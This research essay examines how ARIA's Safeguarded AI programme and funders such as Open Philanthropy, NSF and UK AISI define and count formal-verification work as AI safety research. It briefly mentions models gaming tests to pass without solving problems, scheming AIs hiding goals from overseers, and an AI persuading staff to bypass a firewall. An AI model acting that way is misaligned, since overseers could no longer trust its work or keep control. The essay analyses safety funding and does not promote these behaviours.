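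The safety argument for it is that a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests. Companies often train a model to write programs by rewarding it when a program passes tests, and the model can learn to pass them without solving the problem. A proof has to cover every case. Dalrymple also expected that models trained on ARIA's tools would in turn make those tools more useful. The argument is good, but it covers only tasks whose goals someone can write down exactly, and a model that learns to reason better from such tasks may use that skill on other tasks.

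In April 2025 ARIA considered the machine-learning results dangerous enough to need a special organisation with first-class security, but by November it was inviting the leading companies to train on the tools. These were different outputs, and ARIA had always meant the tools to be open. Still, cancelling the organisation removed the part of the programme that was supposed to review what could safely be released, while the capabilities moved to companies that ARIA does not control.

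All this was an expectation about software that was not yet finished. Under ARIA's 2025 timetable, the platform teams would complete their work in August or September 2027. Companies haven't waited for them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its Claude model, in a collaboration with Theorem, an outside partner, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. This supports Dalrymple's forecast that the abilities would arrive by default, but it also makes it harder to argue that verified software depends on ARIA.

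### The second thesis

Nora Ammann had helped run the programme since before its launch. She took over as director between the November interview and May 2026, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. ARIA published Ammann's thesis that May.

The most important change is in the theory of change. The programme now aims for "societal resilience" instead of the international agreement at the centre of the 2024 game, because ARIA judges that a timely consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann's thesis starts from the problem that AI agents write software far faster than anyone can check it. This leads to security failures, and people don't adopt useful applications because they can't trust them. The thesis doesn't mention extinction or rogue AI.

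The theory section, by contrast, has hardly changed. It still calls for a common language for many kinds of model, and its example of a specification is still a limit on the probability of harm compared with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. A category theorist funded in 2024 could therefore have continued the same work under either thesis.

Ammann's open questions include how well alignment methods will keep working as models improve, and whether to assume that leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". The proofs don't depend on trusting the AI that finds them. But people will also use AI to write the specifications, and a subtly bad specification can pass every check. The new programme therefore relies partly on other safety research succeeding.

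Cybersecurity is the first application. In the call for proposals, ARIA argues that an attack made purely by sending data over a network works by driving software into a state its designers did not intend. If engineers specify every acceptable behaviour and prove that the software stays within it, an attacker cannot reach such a state. DARPA's HACMS programme had shown years earlier that this can work, when software hardened with formal methods withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board. The obstacle was the labour required. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work.

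ARIA acknowledges that the argument leaves out phishing, badly configured systems and tampering with suppliers, and estimates that purely technical attacks account for only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. A specification can also miss a real route of attack, so the call includes a separate team that tries to break what the others have proved. Projects run in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building and proving, a week of attack, and a week to study the results and choose the next target.

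### Why did the heading change?

ARIA changed the heading from "Mathematics for Safe AI" to "Trust Everything, Everywhere" after the second thesis. That May document and ARIA's June 2026 project list still use the old heading, but ARIA's page had changed by 8 August. The programme page explains the other changes at length but gives no reason for this one.

The most likely reason is administrative tidiness. The new heading already had a programme called Scaling Trust, on how AI agents can deal with each other securely, using tools such as cryptography and trusted hardware. A programme on verified software fits well with it. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* calls trust the "bottleneck to collective flourishing", a description broad enough to cover AI safety, online commerce and much else. The change of heading came months after ARIA had redirected the research, so its date is a poor guide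 to when the programme's purpose shifted.

The change of heading was also uneven. The hidden search keywords for ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* page, which covers small grants under the new heading, still include "mathematical ai safety research funding" and "ai alignment seed grants uk". A notice from Innovate UK Business Connect for the autumn round of cybersecurity funding still used the old heading. Whether someone searching for AI safety grants found the programme could depend on which page came up first.

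### Awards and results by December 2026

ARIA had expected to spend £20 million on three to six teams of builders and one team of attackers. By late November 2026 it had announced eight cybersecurity projects worth £22 million. According to ARIA, they range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Applications remain open, with reviews every quarter. The first projects could start in September, so the earliest eight-week cycle would have ended in late October. It is too soon to judge whether the verified systems withstand attack.

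The theory work is further along. By August, ARIA had marked seven of the 22 projects as closed and the other 15 as active. One of the closed projects is Vanessa Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", among the few with AI safety in the title, though "closed" may only mean that the grant ended as planned. Under the 2025 timetable, the theorists were due to give the software teams their joint definition of the programme's languages in September 2026. That month, ARIA's *Funded projects* still described the document as an intended output. Individual teams have published papers with real results, but these are in mathematics and computer science.

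No one has yet shown a complete gatekeeper controlling an important system. The programme no longer includes the machine-learning organisation or the original second stage of applications, so it may well reach its planned end in late 2027 without fully testing its best-known idea. A partial test remains possible, because ARIA hopes to return to physical systems as the tools improve, including systems with a monitor and a backup controller.

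### Safety by another route, or security?

Supporters of the programme can fairly say that resilience was part of it from the beginning. The 2024 thesis proposed to defend humanity against rogue AI by making civilisation harder to attack, and a rogue AI would presumably attack through software. When ARIA announced the change of director, it said the core mission was unchanged and left the tooling teams' contracts and objectives alone. The staff still have safety motives, and the programme's science and technology lead, for example, also helps run a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers. And if nobody will agree to put gatekeepers on powerful AI, strengthening whatever it might attack is a reasonable second choice.

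The case for calling it security research is that the new projects' results would be useful even if AI posed no danger of its own. A verified firewall stops an attack by a criminal gang just as well as one by a rogue AI. DARPA paid for the same kind of work a decade ago without calling it AI safety, in a programme led by Kathleen Fisher, who is now ARIA's chief executive. The gatekeeper was different because it restricted what a powerful AI could do, whatever methods the AI used. A firewall gives no protection against an AI that persuades an employee to let it in, or one that a company has already put in charge of the system behind the firewall.

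The second reading seems right for most of the cybersecurity money, and the first for much of the rest. ARIA chose the theory and sociotechnical teams, and began the platform, to make gatekeepers possible. ARIA's later change of plans doesn't erase that purpose, but it does weaken the theory of change for whatever those teams produce from now on. Most of the £22 million for cybersecurity is better treated as security research that could also reduce risk from AI. One exception is work on containing AI agents, because it protects people from the AI itself. Counting the Android project as AI safety work would require a written argument that it reduces a specific AI risk more than ordinary security work does.

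## How do other funders decide whether to pay for this work as safety research?

ARIA built its programme around one proposal, so a project qualified if it was needed to carry out that proposal. Most funders have no such proposal to work from, so they write eligibility rules, which differ on what makes a project safety research.

The first large round of AI safety grants, in 2015, included formal methods. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, divided about $7 million among 37 teams, with most of the money coming from Elon Musk. Verification was one of the main headings in the research agenda behind the call, so applicants did not have to argue that it counted as safety research. André Platzer, who worked on the water-tank proof, received a grant for faster verification of physical systems controlled by AI. Owain Evans and colleagues used probabilistic programs to infer what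 people value from their choices, including mistaken ones. The institute was therefore treating these subjects as safety research before ARIA did in 2024.

### Open Philanthropy: does it apply to language models?

Ten years later, a much larger call for proposals did not mention formal verification, world models or probabilistic programming. Open Philanthropy, a major American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research in five months. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas, with typical grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Most of the areas concern large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. For example, researchers might look for inputs that defeat a model's safety training, or test whether it only pretends to share its developers' aims.

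The deciding rule, given in the frequently asked questions, is that a project "should either study LLMs or have insights that are plausibly transferable to LLMs". A tool that proves railway controllers correct would fail this rule, even if it made the railway much safer, unless the applicant could explain how the method would carry over to a language model.

Researchers could still have submitted a proposal like guaranteed safe AI as a "moonshot", meaning an entirely new approach to aligning superintelligent systems. Applicants had to explain how they would deal with scheming, in which an AI hides its real goals from its overseers. The gatekeeper is well suited to this because it doesn't rely on the AI's honesty. But Open Philanthropy set a "high bar" for moonshots and encouraged applicants who could work in another area to do so. It set the same bar for more transparent architectures, where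 it wanted new language models at least as capable as Pythia, a family of small open models. An explicit world model that doesn't handle language would have been a poor fit there.

Open Philanthropy said that its list leaned toward areas its evaluators knew well and was not a ranking of importance, and that some money would go to work outside it, so the list does not imply a judgment against verification. Open Philanthropy had also funded verification two years earlier, when it gave $5 million to a National Science Foundation programme on ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems. It classed that grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

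The more likely explanation is a general move toward experiments on current models. Ryan Kidd, who also makes safety grants, wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024) that the main technical safety funders had "pivoted more towards applied research". Nora Ammann, now the director of Safeguarded AI, was previously research director at PIBBSS, a research organisation. People outside verification theory also felt left out. A commenter on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI* regretted that so little of the call was about building AI that does what its developer intends, and expected little from the moonshots.

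One part of the call shares an ambition with guaranteed safe AI. Open Philanthropy pointed out, under the heading "Trust from first principles", that people trust nuclear power plants and rockets because of well-tested theories, and it wanted something similar for AI. Its favoured project there was estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million conversations. A developer who tests it on 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but it would happen about 100 times in 100 million conversations with users. Researchers would try to estimate the probability from the model's internal structure instead of waiting for an example. The result would be a number for the risk, as in ARIA's specifications, but it would be an estimate without a proof certificate.

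A more detailed guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), adds a condition that excludes much ordinary reliability work. In the area on unsafe inputs, projects had to study cases in which a model competently pursues a bad goal. Hallucinations and honest mistakes did not count, because the funder expected them to disappear as companies made their models more capable. This condition applies the counterfactual test to a problem instead of a grant. It also disadvantages many verification projects, whose purpose is to rule out mistakes.

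### The National Science Foundation: what is the evidence?

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds much of American academic computer science, had nearly the opposite rule for the programme that received Open Philanthropy's $5 million. It planned to spend $20 million over two years on "learning-enabled systems", meaning any system with a machine-learning component, whether a chatbot, a self-driving car or a power grid. The NSF judged applicants on whether they could say exactly what safety meant and how they would establish it.

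NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) required each proposal to:

- state in plain English what it would mean for the whole system to be safe;
- identify the assumptions about the environment under which the safety properties would hold;
- provide a technique for establishing how far the system has those properties;
- test the technique by rigorous simulation, prototyping and integration with a real learning system.

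Anyone who claimed that a system met its specification had to supply "rigorous evidence" from mathematical proof, analysis backed by experiments, or both. These requirements are close to the three parts of guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues published more than a year later. The environmental assumptions serve the same purpose as the world model, though they could be much simpler. NSF was more cautious about proof, warning that verifying a learned component for every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible". It expected many guarantees to rest on systematically generated data from realistic but pessimistic conditions.

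NSF also set the clearest exclusion in any of these calls. It ruled out proposals that increased safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of improving ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy on standard tasks. For example, NSF would not have used this programme to fund a better video model for robots on the grounds that better predictions would mean fewer collisions, though that may be true. The rule didn't exclude work that improved both safety and performance, so reviewers still had to judge what "primarily" meant in each case.

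NSF also excluded research on securing learning systems against adversaries. That would have ruled out ARIA's verified firewalls and most of the other work in ARIA's cybersecurity round. Ordinary software would also have been ineligible, because NSF required a learning component.

In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of nearly $1 million each. It did not give amounts for individual projects, but the programme offered smaller grants of up to $800,000 and larger ones of up to $1.5 million. One of the larger grants went to a University of Pennsylvania team that combines formal methods with reinforcement learning, according to Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*. Another Pennsylvania award, one of the smaller grants, appears to fund work on monitoring systems in unfamiliar environments and using the findings to improve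 their design.

The award closest to the theory that ARIA funds went to the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta University. *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* proposes a new temporal logic (a formal language for statements about what happens over time) and tools to verify such statements for neural networks. With such a language, a user could ask whether a vehicle always keeps its distance, or how likely it is to do so for the next ten minutes. Princeton researchers received money for a supervisor that watches robots and intervenes when necessary, which resembles the monitor in the gatekeeper scheme.

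These projects address safety, but most of them protect drivers, patients or electricity users from failures of fairly narrow systems. In NSF's summaries, only a project at Harvard mentions generative AI, and only one at UCLA and the University of Illinois mentions alignment with human values. NSF did include "competently achieving unintended objectives", a central worry in AI alignment, among the failures it wanted to prevent. Still, a total of Open Philanthropy's spending on risks from advanced AI will include money that supported research on power systems and self-driving cars.

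### The Alignment Project: which danger does it address?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, leads a grant programme called the Alignment Project. Projects can use any method, but they must address one of two challenges set out in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*. The first is to prevent AI systems from endangering "our collective security", even when they try to. The second is to design systems that don't try to.

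UK AISI arranges its list of research areas by academic discipline, so that an economist or a mathematician can go straight to familiar problems. When it announced the fund, it said it had deliberately chosen areas that it thinks the AI safety community "currently underrates". Formal methods are much better represented here than in Open Philanthropy's call. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* suggests tools that would turn an argument in ordinary language into causal models or probabilistic programs, "regarded as world models". It also names Safeguarded AI as an approach that such tools could support, and includes questions on category theory.

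Each of these technical questions comes with a reason. For example, an AI can use vague language to mislead people, and a formal argument is easier for a person, another AI or a proof checker to examine. The same area includes Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, where one problem is how to train an AI to keep track of its uncertainty. Suppose the evidence makes one explanation of an event 60% likely and another 40%. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to teach a model to give the more likely explanation every time and never the other. Bengio's team prefers a method that trains the model to produce each explanation in proportion to its probability.

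A researcher whose subject isn't on the list could still apply. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that the institute had no preference between theory and experiment and would accept work on vision models if applicants could show its relevance to AI safety. Research on the security of AI software and hardware was eligible "if linked to AI safety and security risks". The institute would therefore consider security work only if applicants made roughly the argument that a surveyor would need from ARIA's Android project.

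More than 800 teams applied, and UK AISI shortlisted 101 and gave grants to 60. The round was worth £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded, won a grant to develop Scientist AI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a design in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It doesn't give the size of the award, but grants in this round ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Bengio also sits on the programme's advisory board, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, so his role needn't have given LawZero an advantage, but an outsider would want to know how the moderation board handled the connection.

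Four Canadian awards each give a team $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Zhijing Jin's team will use game theory to seek "provable guarantees" for groups of AI agents, and Bei Jiang's will estimate the probability of failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. Jiang's project would also have fit Open Philanthropy's call, and Jin's might have if the agents were language models.

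The Alignment Project funded some methods that UK AISI's own researchers doubted. UK AISI's alignment team wrote in its research agenda that full formal verification "may be too hard to realistically achieve". The team preferred what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which combine an argument that a training process would produce an honest system if it ran for long enough with evidence that the training is approaching that result. Funding methods that seem unlikely to succeed is reasonable in a portfolio of 60 projects, but it means that a grant from the Alignment Project is much stronger evidence that the work addresses misaligned AI than that the funder expects it to succeed.

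The grants are also weak evidence of the researchers' purpose. Staff worked with shortlisted applicants for several weeks and helped them sharpen their theory of change. This probably improved the projects, but when a proposal explains convincingly how logic research would reduce risk, a reader can't tell whether the researcher had that explanation in mind before applying.

The awards may not all have been decided by the same criteria. UK AISI's *How to apply* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. The coalition behind the programme includes ARIA, OpenAI, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds scientific research.

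Another member of the coalition, Renaissance Philanthropy, also runs the AI for Math Fund with the trading firm XTX Markets. The fund pays for proof assistants, data sets and other tools that help people and AI systems do formal mathematics. Its stated aim is to speed up progress in mathematics, so applicants don't need to name a danger from AI. Someone who improves Lean's software library could honestly describe much the same work as a tool for mathematicians when applying there and as a step toward checkable AI when applying to a safety funder.

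### One grantmaker's doubts

Some safety funding depends on individual judgment rather than a written definition. Manifund, a website for charitable grants, gives budgets to individuals called regrantors, who spend them as they think best and publish their reasons. One regrantor is Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research nonprofit FAR AI.

Damiano Fornasiere and Pietro Greiner were about to join Bengio's safety team in Montreal and needed money to live there while they waited for visas. They asked for $10,000 in *Relocating to Montreal to work full time on AI safety*, and Gleave gave all of it. Another regrantor had earlier granted them $60,000 to write a paper on agency and disempowerment.

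Gleave supported the grant for mostly practical reasons. The two had relevant experience, and the money would let each of them work in person for three more months, which is important at the start of a new research agenda. The grant would fund six person-months of work at about $1,700 each.

Gleave's reservations were about the research itself, which was theory to support Scientist AI (Gleave calls it the "AI Scientist" agenda). Gleave doubted that anyone could carry out the ambitious versions. The more manageable work, such as the team's earlier paper on Bayesian oracles, was "theoretically neat" but seemed to push the hard parts of the problem "into e.g. the safety specification". Gleave funded the research anyway because enough other people were excited about the agenda to make some cheap exploration worthwhile.

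A Bayesian oracle uses several theories of the world to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm. Suppose it gives 90% probability to a theory on which the action is harmless, and 10% to one on which the action has a 30% chance of causing harm. The average risk is 3%, but a cautious oracle would use 30% until the evidence had ruled out the worse theory. Mathematicians can prove useful results about when this kind of caution is enough. The doubt arises because the calculation takes the meaning of "harm" as given, and defining harm may be most of the difficulty for, say, an AI that advises a government.

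A critic later argued online that the remark should not appear among serious objections to guaranteed safe AI, because Gleave had given no reasons and was reporting a vague bad feeling. The person who had included it kept a short summary, with a link in a footnote, because it came from someone contributing to the project. The critic is partly right, since Gleave doesn't explain why the ambitious versions seem intractable, and readers can't check an impression. But the critic was less fair in quoting the remark without its last few words, which are about the specification and do give a reason, though a very short one. The example of the water tank draining into the cellar illustrates the same weakness.

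The note explains a $10,000 decision to people who might want to add their own money. It was never meant as a critique, and it is unusually candid for a note of this kind.

Gleave treated other theoretical work in much the same way. A $10,530 grant paid for introductory material on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how complicated models learn. Gleave wrote that it was "definitely not me endorsing singular learning theory". Gleave expected a better understanding of neural networks to help people who want reliable systems more than people who want systems that mostly work, but worried that the grant might backfire by advancing capabilities, since that understanding would help both groups. None of the three calls gives applicants such a direct account of how to compare safety with capabilities.

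Gleave also gave $50,000 to Timaeus, a research group that applies the same theory, despite doubting that the approach would explain much. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Timaeus has since merged with another organisation, Resolution, and won $160 million from Coefficient Giving, its largest AI safety grant. A small grant to doubtful theory can therefore lead to a large organisation, though this doesn't settle whether the theory is right.

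### The same projects under different rules

We can apply the written rules to the projects from the earlier comparison, and also to a verified firewall and a neural network that drives a car within proved limits. The entries are judgements about scope, and reviewers who saw full proposals might disagree.

| Project | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | NSF, 2023 | UK AISI, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
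| Eliciting latent knowledge | Likely | Possible | Likely |
| Computational mechanics | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| Modal types | Unlikely | No learning component | Needs a link to misaligned AI |
| Constraint programming | Unlikely | No learning component | Needs a link to misaligned AI |
| Neural car controller with proved limits | Unlikely | Likely | Needs a link to misaligned AI |
| Verified firewall | Unlikely | No | Needs a link to misaligned AI |
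| Learned video model | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |

The car controller is the clearest example of the disagreement. For NSF it is almost an ideal project, because it has a learning component, a precise specification and a proof. Open Philanthropy would ask what can be learned from it about language models. UK AISI would ask how it helps against an AI that attempts something dangerous, and the applicants might have an answer, since the proved limits hold regardless of the network's goal.

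None of these funders required applicants to have a history of caring about AI risk, and Open Philanthropy encouraged people who had "barely thought about" its topics to apply. The funders' rules concern what a project would do. This is sensible for a funder that wants to attract new people, but it means a list of grants doesn't reliably show how many researchers see themselves as working on AI safety.

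NSF and ARIA judge work mainly by its method. ARIA chose particular branches of mathematics, while NSF would accept any technique that produced rigorous evidence. UK AISI judges work mainly by the danger it addresses. Open Philanthropy also started from dangers and said it might ask applicants to connect their work to them, but its preference for language models narrowed the choice of methods.

The scope rules barely address whether a project would go ahead without the grant. UK AISI made applicants declare any other funding, which would help a reviewer judge this. Gleave came closest to an estimate, by working out how many extra months in Montreal the $10,000 would pay for.

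## How do surveys of the field count this work?

A funder's list of grants covers only what one organisation paid for, so measuring how much AI safety research consists of world models, probabilistic programming or verification requires looking across funders. Surveys that do this differ in what they count. One group reviews research agendas every year, most recently in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is a headcount of organisations. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, counts papers. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists topics that need research but doesn't count existing work.

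| Survey | Unit | What gets in | Who decides borderline cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arb Research | Research agendas, with a range of FTE and a list of outputs | Technical work meant to prevent large unintended harm from future AI | The reviewers, after comments from researchers |
| McAleese | FTE at named organisations | Organisations that focus on safety or contribute significantly to it | McAleese |
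| Emerging Technology Observatory | Published papers | Papers that a computer program classes as AI safety | The people who built the program |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Research topics | Topics that the contributors consider priorities | The contributors |

### The annual review of agendas

The 2025 edition of Arb Research's survey groups papers and teams with similar methods or aims into about 70 agendas. It counts work as AI safety only if the work is "intended to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects". Work by a mathematician who was interested only in the mathematics would not count, whoever paid for it.

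With several thousand papers to cover, the reviewers could hardly ask each author what they had intended. In the 2024 edition they write, "The inclusion criterion is vibes", meaning whether something seemed relevant to them. That is closer to a quick judgement about theory of change than to a test of the author's purpose.

The 2024 review could be generous in this judgement. For example, it lists the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe and colleagues, who study how neural networks learn, at 10 to 50 FTE, the same range it gives guaranteed safe AI. The reviewers say that only part of the group's work is related to safety, but they don't estimate how much. They describe its theory of change as the idea that biologists' research on learning might be useful to somebody else who works on safety.

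The 2024 entry for guaranteed safe AI also listed publicly announced funding of over $10 million. This was true but doesn't help much in estimating the agenda's size, since ARIA's programme alone had a budget of £59 million, or about $75 million at the time. In 2025 the reviewers stopped collecting funding figures and widened the staff estimate to between 10 and 100 FTE. They spent about two hours on each entry, up from one hour the year before, and used only public information, so they probably couldn't have given a more precise estimate.

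Before publishing the 2025 edition, they showed a draft to ten friends in the field and then asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best. Nora Ammann, who helped run ARIA's programme, is thanked in both years. Tan Zhi-Xuan, who co-wrote one of the five outputs listed under guaranteed safe AI, is thanked in 2025. People like these are the most likely to notice a mistake, but they also have an interest in how the entry looks.

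Dalrymple, ARIA's first programme director, also influenced the review through a list of AI alignment problems written in 2023. The reviewers use Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), which is based on that list, to record which problems each agenda might help with. They list five problems for guaranteed safe AI and three for Scientist AI. Guaranteed safe AI could be expected to do well on a list based on one by its best-known advocate, so these tags are weak evidence that it addresses more of the danger than other agendas do.

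Learned world models mostly fall outside the review. *AI in 2025 gestalt*, a companion essay, gives "world model" at least four meanings and discusses the topic under progress in systems other than language models. One exception is the entry "Half of FAIR including JEPA" in the 2025 list of inactive agendas. FAIR is Meta's AI research laboratory, and JEPA is a design for learned world models that Yann LeCun developed there. The list gives no reason for treating this work as a former safety agenda.

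### Why the entries don't add up to a total

The review lists some people and projects under more than one agenda. For example, it names Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate under both guaranteed safe AI and the safety of reinforcement learning. This makes it easier for newcomers to find researchers to contact, but anyone who adds up the FTE estimates will count some people twice.

Arb Research's survey also spreads ARIA-funded work across several categories. It lists ARIA as a funder of guaranteed safe AI, Scientist AI, and an agenda on aligning AI with human practices and institutions. Fernando Rosas, whose ARIA project uses computational mechanics to build world models, appears under "natural abstractions", the study of whether different minds arrive at the same concepts. In 2024 Vanessa Kosoy had a separate entry of 3 full-time equivalents, with a footnote about ARIA paying for work on guaranteed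 safe AI.

The 2024 review gave the National Science Foundation's programme on learning-enabled systems its own entry, although the programme's conditions for applicants closely resembled the parts of guaranteed safe AI. The entry lists more than 10 FTE and $18 million in funding. The only funder it names is Open Philanthropy, but Open Philanthropy's own grant to the programme was $5 million. Counting the two entries as one line of research would raise the funding total for guaranteed safe AI from $10 million to at least $28 million.

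### Counting people by employer

McAleese began with a spreadsheet of organisations. It lists 70 that do technical safety research, of which 67 were active in 2025, and gives each an estimated number of FTE. McAleese found them with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate the numbers. The active organisations have 604 FTE between them. (The last line of the published table gives 645, but the rows add up to 629, including 25 at organisations that have closed.)

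Every organisation goes into a single category, so the category totals don't reliably show how many people work on each topic. All 40 FTE at Anthropic are under interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, although Anthropic does several other kinds of safety research. ARIA is the only organisation under "Provably safe AI", with 1 FTE. LawZero, which is developing Scientist AI, has 10 FTE under "Misc technical AI safety research".

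The likely explanation is that ARIA employs few researchers. It pays people at universities and companies, who appear in the spreadsheet only if their employer does. If each of ARIA's 22 theory projects funded only one half-time researcher, the total would be 11 FTE.

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, argued in a comment that the headcount measures "the number of people working at AI safety organizations" and so misses people whose institutions don't describe themselves that way, which is common in universities. The researcher also thought that several Chinese groups were missing, and that CHAI had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff instead of the 10 in the table.

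McAleese agreed that the count used the number of people at safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field, and gave the example of a language-model researcher who spends part of the week on alignment but isn't counted. McAleese suggested adding an "other" category. The CHAI researcher replied that part-time researchers were only part of the problem, because some people work on safety more or less full time without using the label or belonging to a safety organisation.

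The second group matters most for formal methods. A programming-language theorist with an ARIA grant may work full-time on a project funded for safety and still not be counted, because they are employed by a university computer science department. An "other" category would help only if someone looked for such people.

Surveys can also overcount. McAleese's separate table of non-technical organisations lists the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25 FTE, but a researcher there estimated that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI. The CHAI researcher expected undercounting to be the larger error overall. That is hard to check for the whole field, but it seems clearly right for verification.

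### What if ARIA's one person were fifty?

We can see how much this matters by taking McAleese's total and replacing ARIA's 1 FTE with the review's estimate for guaranteed safe AI. The other active organisations have 603 FTE. If *g* is the number working on guaranteed safe AI, its share of the field is

*g*/(603 + *g*).

| Figure used | FTE for guaranteed safe AI | Total FTE | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
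| McAleese's row for ARIA | 1 | 604 | 0.2% |
| Low estimate, 2024 and 2025 | 10 | 613 | 1.6% |
| High estimate, 2024 | 50 | 653 | 7.7% |
| High estimate, 2025 | 100 | 703 | 14.2% |

With the 2024 estimates, the share rises from about 0.2% to between 1.6% and 7.7%. Guaranteed safe AI could therefore be a negligible or a substantial part of the field. The change would also distort any measure of growth. McAleese's model has technical FTE growing by 21% a year, or about 105 new FTE in the year leading up to the total of 604. Adding 49 by changing one row would look like nearly half a year's growth.

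These figures are rough. The 2024 estimate and the headcount come from different years. Using the 2025 estimate fixes this but makes the range even wider. The replacement also changes what the row counts, because the review's estimate includes people who may have no connection with ARIA.

Some of the 50 FTE for guaranteed safe AI may already be counted elsewhere in McAleese's table. The 2024 entry for guaranteed safe AI lists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, and the table has rows for LawZero, CHAI and Tegmark's group. If the 50 FTE include all 10 at LawZero, removing LawZero's separate row leaves a total of 643 and a share of 7.8%, almost the same as before. But the correction could matter a great deal at the low end. If the true figure for guaranteed safe AI were 10 and all of them worked at LawZero, nobody would be left for ARIA's 22 theory teams.

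The size of the rest of the field is just as uncertain. McAleese puts the technical FTE at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at 85 combined. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at such companies, work "in some sense" on iterative alignment alone, which means adjusting models' behaviour by further training. Adding 500 people to the total would reduce the high 2024 estimate of verification's share from 7.7% to about 4.3%. Counting a company's ordinary training staff as safety researchers can therefore affect that share as much as decisions about what counts as verification.

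### Seven papers out of 800

The 2025 review lists five outputs for guaranteed safe AI and two for Scientist AI. The whole review has about 800 links (700 in one passage), so the two agendas together make up slightly under 1% of them. By comparison, sparse coding, a way of breaking a network's internal activity into recognisable pieces, has 44 outputs and an estimated 50 to 100 full-time equivalents (FTE).

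The five outputs for guaranteed safe AI are a benchmark for planning by language-model agents, a benchmark for writing programs with proofs of their correctness, a set of tools for specifying and verifying code, a National Science Foundation workshop report, and an essay on formal methods by Quinn Dougherty. Their titles suggest that none is about category theory or the theory of probabilistic programming, which make up much of ARIA's research. *AI in a vat*, Rosas and colleagues' paper on simulations for testing AI agents, came out in 2025 but isn't one of the five.

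The count of two outputs for Scientist AI may be too high. One is the paper by Bengio and colleagues that proposed the idea. The other is "The More You Automate, the Less You See: Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Systems", which, judging by its title, is about AI systems that carry out research automatically. Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to explain the world without acting in it, so a warning about automated researchers is only loosely related to it.

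AE Studio, which has its own entry, pointed out in a comment that the titles of its three listed outputs were invented, although the links led to real work. A critique listed in the same entry didn't exist, and its link was a placeholder. The reviewers had used language models for simple tasks such as extracting titles and sorting papers, and then checked the results by hand, but with so many links to check, they missed these errors. The number of outputs in the entry may still be right, but individual titles need to be checked against their links.

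### What a search for "AI safety" misses

Arb Research collected more than 3,000 candidate links. The reviewers searched arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, for titles or abstracts containing "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability". They also took every paper by about 120 AI safety researchers and read through two online forums where such researchers post. A language model filtered the results, and people made the final selection.

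The search terms work well for chatbot research, whose authors want safety researchers to find their papers, but badly for verification. For example, the queue paper from ARIA's modal types project mentions its link to a safety programme in the acknowledgements, which a search of titles and abstracts doesn't cover.

Searching for "safety" alone would instead return too many papers. In formal methods, a safety property is any statement that something bad never happens, such as "the tank never overflows" or "this program never divides by zero". Researchers have proved such properties of compilers, railway signals and network protocols for decades. A surveyor would have to sort through a large part of computer science to find the few papers connected with advanced AI.

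The narrow search also distorts the proportions between subjects. Suppose 1,000 papers deserve to count, 900 on language models and 100 on verification. If 90% of the language-model papers use the phrase "AI safety" but only 10% of the verification papers do, the search finds 810 papers on language models and 10 on verification. Verification then appears to be 1.2% of the field instead of 10%. Covering more years or websites wouldn't correct this, because the same habits of wording would produce the same proportions.

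The list of 120 researchers could help find papers that don't use the phrase, but someone has to know that a person is a safety researcher before adding them. The list would probably omit a logician who received a first safety grant in 2024. The survey would also consider every paper by an established safety researcher, including any on unrelated subjects.

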